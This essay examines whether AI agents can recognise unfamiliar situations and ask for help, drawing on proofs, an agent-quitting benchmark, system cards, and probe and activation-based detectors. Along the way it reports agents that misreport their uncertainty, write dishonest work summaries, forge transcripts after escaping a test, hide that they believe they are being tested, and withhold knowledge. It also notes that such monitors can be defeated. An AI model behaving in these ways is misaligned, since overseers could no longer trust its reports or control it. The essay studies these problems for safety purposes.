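Plaut considers unfamiliar situations unavoidable, because no training set can cover everything and the world keeps changing after training. Constant human supervision would be too slow and require too many people, and an AI supervisor could itself fail in unfamiliar situations. Plaut would instead train agents to recognise when they are uncertain or out of distribution, ask a person for help, and act cautiously until it arrives. One person could then supervise many agents.

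An agent may need help when a wrong choice is permanent. For example, it might have to choose between two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever, with nothing to indicate which is which. The agent can't learn the answer by trial and error, but a mentor who knows it can demonstrate the right action.

Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar states can work even when mistakes are permanent. In their method, both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the requests grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 10 times in its first 100 steps (10%) and 100 times in its first 10,000 (1%).

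The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that the agent can measure exactly how similar two states are. It therefore assumes that the agent can recognize unfamiliar states perfectly, an ability language models have not been shown to have. Plaut calls this assumption unrealistic.

In 2026, Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor. Their agent can either follow its learned policy or take a safe fallback action that gives zero reward. They assume that the learned policy's reward can't drop suddenly as states become less familiar. Suppose this reward is 1 in a completely familiar state and falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. Then the reward can't be negative within a distance of 0.5, and it can't be worse than −1 at a distance of 1. The agent can therefore explore slightly unfamiliar states at limited risk and use the fallback further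 out. But a situation can look almost familiar and still be disastrous. For example, one wrong character in a computer command can delete the wrong files.

In practice, warnings can also come too late. The CoinRun agents that relied on uncertainty mostly asked for help after they had passed the coin, and the best alarm for dangerous drops by Haider's robot arm came too late in about a third of cases.

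### Telling agents to quit

A language-model agent can also stop when it is unsure. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* on 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools, such as a bank account, a smart lock or a medical record system. The user means no harm but leaves out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give a delivery person called Alice Smith access to the house without making clear which Alice Smith they mean.

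They ran 12 language models, counting one model's two modes separately, with three prompts. One didn't mention quitting, and another allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences, needed more information about the task or the situation, or didn't know enough to judge what its actions might do. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

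Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by just 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which explicit instructions can overcome. The effect of the detailed instructions varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
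|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small drop in helpfulness is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring model must have given some credit for quitting, perhaps when the agent explained what it needed to know. If Claude 4 Sonnet had scored zero for helpfulness whenever it quit, it would have needed an average of 3.7 on the remaining tasks to reach 1.03 overall, and the maximum is 3. Giving credit for quitting may be reasonable, but the user still didn't get the task done.

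The test also can't measure how often an agent would quit needlessly, because every task contains a planted risk. An agent that quit every task immediately would look very safe. Plaut, who worked on the study, adds that it used only one set of tasks and doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a prompt that emphasises safety. The models tested are also no longer the latest.

Most of the reasons to quit concern risk or missing instructions, which an agent can recognise by reading the request carefully. A model's training text contains many everyday problems like an ambiguous name. The results are good evidence that instructions can make an agent more cautious, but weak evidence that it can tell when a situation is unlike its training.

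### Agents that have a reason to misreport

Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent, meaning one with goals its designers didn't intend, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he proposes using the method during training, not as a monitor for catching such agents after release. Designers would make the agent uncertain about its own objective, which would give it an incentive to ask, because the answer would help it learn what that objective is.

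In a hypothetical example, an agent assigns a 60% chance that an action is what people want, which would earn 1 point, and a 40% chance that it is harmful, which would lose 2. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points, and doing nothing scores zero. If the agent asks first and acts only when the answer is yes, it expects 0.6 points minus the penalty for asking, so it has an incentive to ask if that penalty is less than 0.6 points.

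An agent that is certain people want an action gains nothing by asking them first, so an agent that is confidently wrong about its objective has no incentive to ask. Because training on right-or-wrong rewards tends to make models more certain, designers can't assume that a trained model will still be uncertain enough to ask.

In reply, Plaut defends asking for help as a training method but gives up self-report as a check on an agent whose goals are in doubt. Other records that an agent writes about itself have the same weakness. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found successful forgeries in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

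### How often an alarm would be right

Even an honest alarm can be wrong most of the time if unfamiliar cases are rare. Let π be the share of cases that are unfamiliar, d the share of those that set off the alarm, and f the share of familiar cases that set it off. The chance that an alarm is right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

As an illustration, the table applies Gemma's two pairs of detection rates for injected concepts, one from before and one from after researchers removed its refusal direction, to 10,000 hypothetical cases, of which 100 are unfamiliar. These rates don't show how well Gemma or any other model detects unfamiliar situations.

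| | Catches 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms | Catches 10.8%, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases caught | 64 | 11 |
| Unfamiliar cases missed | 36 | 89 |
| False alarms | 723 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 100% |
| Chance that a case without an alarm is unfamiliar | 0.4% | 0.9% |

With the more sensitive alarm, people would investigate 787 cases to find 64 unfamiliar ones, and might start to ignore it. Every case the other alarm flags is unfamiliar, but it misses nearly nine in ten unfamiliar cases. When it doesn't go off, the chance that a case is unfamiliar is 0.9%, hardly lower than the original 1%.

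This problem can go unnoticed in experiments because they often use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar cases. In such a test, the more sensitive alarm would be right 90% of the time.

It also takes a large test to show that false alarms are rare. If an alarm stays silent on 100 familiar cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, less than 4% of the warnings from the alarm that catches 10.8% of unfamiliar cases would be correct.

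### What current models report

System cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety test results, show some progress in 2026, but they also show that confident wording remains a poor guide. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of another Anthropic card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This is encouraging for people who supervise agents, because they often read an agent's summary instead of its full record.

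In July, however, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was actually unsure of. This failure matters most for a warning. To find such cases, Anthropic must have had evidence of the model's uncertainty besides the stated answer, and an ordinary user wouldn't have that evidence.

The meaning of a model's reports of uncertainty can also change from one version to the next. Anthropic reported in September that, on factual questions it had to answer from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. This looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a change in what the model knows. Anyone who had learned how far to trust Mythos 5's answers would have had to measure this again for Mythos 5.1.

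Instructions can also change a model's reports. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew were false when the prompt asked it to and it judged the harm low. So an operator can't assume that honesty measured under one prompt will hold under another.

Commercial models also showed limited self-knowledge in Park and colleagues' trivia tests, and they can misjudge novelty in their own work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card, which describes Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise in which it assisted teams of scientists. The model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Judging whether an idea is new to science is different from recognising an unfamiliar input, but an agent doing research would need both abilities to know when to consult an expert.

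### Readings from outside the model

If a model's own report is unreliable, a separate detector could give the warning. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) built a small system in which a detector controls how a vision-language model answers. The detector compares each input with a memory of concepts that users have taught the system and produces a novelty score from about 0 to 1. The system instructs the model to answer plainly if the score is below 0.35, to offer a tentative answer if it is from 0.35 to 0.65, and to treat the concept as new and ask the user about it if it is above 0.65.

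Mouchon tested how well three scores separated 15 concepts the system had been taught from 15 it had not, across eight different draws. The detector's AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's stated confidence. The probability the model assigned to knowing a concept rather than not knowing it had an AUROC of 0.292. This is worse than chance, because the model reported knowing invented concepts as confidently as real ones.

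The comparison favours the detector, because "known" means stored in the memory that the detector searches. The detector wouldn't recognise a concept the model had learned in pretraining unless someone had also taught it to the system. The detector also needed careful adjustment. With raw similarity scores, one new image got a novelty score of 0.39, in the middle range where the model began to hallucinate. The method is most useful when designers can list what the system is supposed to know, such as the parts in a factory.

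Probes measure a model's internal activations, and their results can contradict the model's answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that looks for a stronger reaction when a suspect sees a true detail of a crime among false ones. Dingeto gave a model multiple-choice questions and recorded its activations at the end of each option. Using questions the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, Dingeto took the average difference in activations between right and wrong options as the direction for "recognised as correct". On a new question, the score r_j of option j is the projection of that option's activations onto this direction.

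Dingeto's alarm compares the most strongly recognised option with the one the model gives:

D = max_j r_j − r_output

A high D suggests that the model recognises one answer but gives another. When researchers prompted eight open models to hide their knowledge, the most strongly recognised option was correct 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was correct 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After researchers used training to remove knowledge from a model, recognition fell to about the level for unknown questions. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that is withholding knowledge from one that lacks it.

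This partly answers the worry about misreporting, but the alarm was less accurate than those figures suggest. In three models altered to hide or suppress knowledge, it distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89. It also requires access to the unaltered model, and a developer can defeat it by training a model to disguise its recognition. Most of the tests concern known facts with a short list of possible answers, and an agent in a new situation usually doesn't have such a list.

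A newer kind of tool translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector, but it doesn't have to be true as a person would read it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, notes that descriptions can contain false claims and can vary with the layer, so auditors need to check them in other ways.

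These tools are becoming more important because models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already uses translated activations in some of its working monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

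Outside readings also share a weakness with self-reports: the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using a model's internals to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

### When the unusual situation is a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method detected this belief on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

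Recognising a test is a form of noticing, but it makes the test less informative. If a model is more careful or more candid when it recognises a test, its warnings will be better in tests than in ordinary use. Familiarity, as well as unfamiliarity, can lead to this recognition. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark, so a model may recognise its problems because they resemble text from its training.

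### Which report suits which decision

A model's stated confidence can help a user decide whether to check a fact, as long as someone has measured that version's calibration on the same kind of question with a similar prompt. An explicit "I don't know" is useful too. But a confident answer on an obscure subject still needs checking, because models are most likely to be confidently wrong about obscure subjects.

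An operator choosing which of a model's outputs to review mainly needs to rank them well by risk. If reviewers can check 5% of the outputs, they should check the 5% with the highest risk scores, whether or not those scores are calibrated. A probe or the agreement among repeated samples may rank outputs better than the model's own report of uncertainty.

For an agent about to take an action that it can't undo, the right threshold depends on the cost of stopping. If the chance of harm is p, the harm would cost H, and a check costs c and always prevents the harm, then checking is worthwhile when

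pH > c

If every unfamiliar case in the earlier illustration would lead to harm, an alarm that is right 8% of the time is worth acting on when the harm would be more than about 12 times as bad as the burden of checking. When the check is a short question to the user, a bank transfer to a new account would easily meet that condition, but correcting a typing error in a draft wouldn't. The agent should therefore ask before the transfer, even though most such questions will turn out to be unnecessary.

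If a developer relied on warnings to decide whether an agent can have access to a hospital's records or a company's servers, the absence of a warning would have to count as evidence of safety. No current self-report or external measurement is reliable enough for that. Limits on what the agent can do, and human approval for its most dangerous actions, protect people even when there is no warning.
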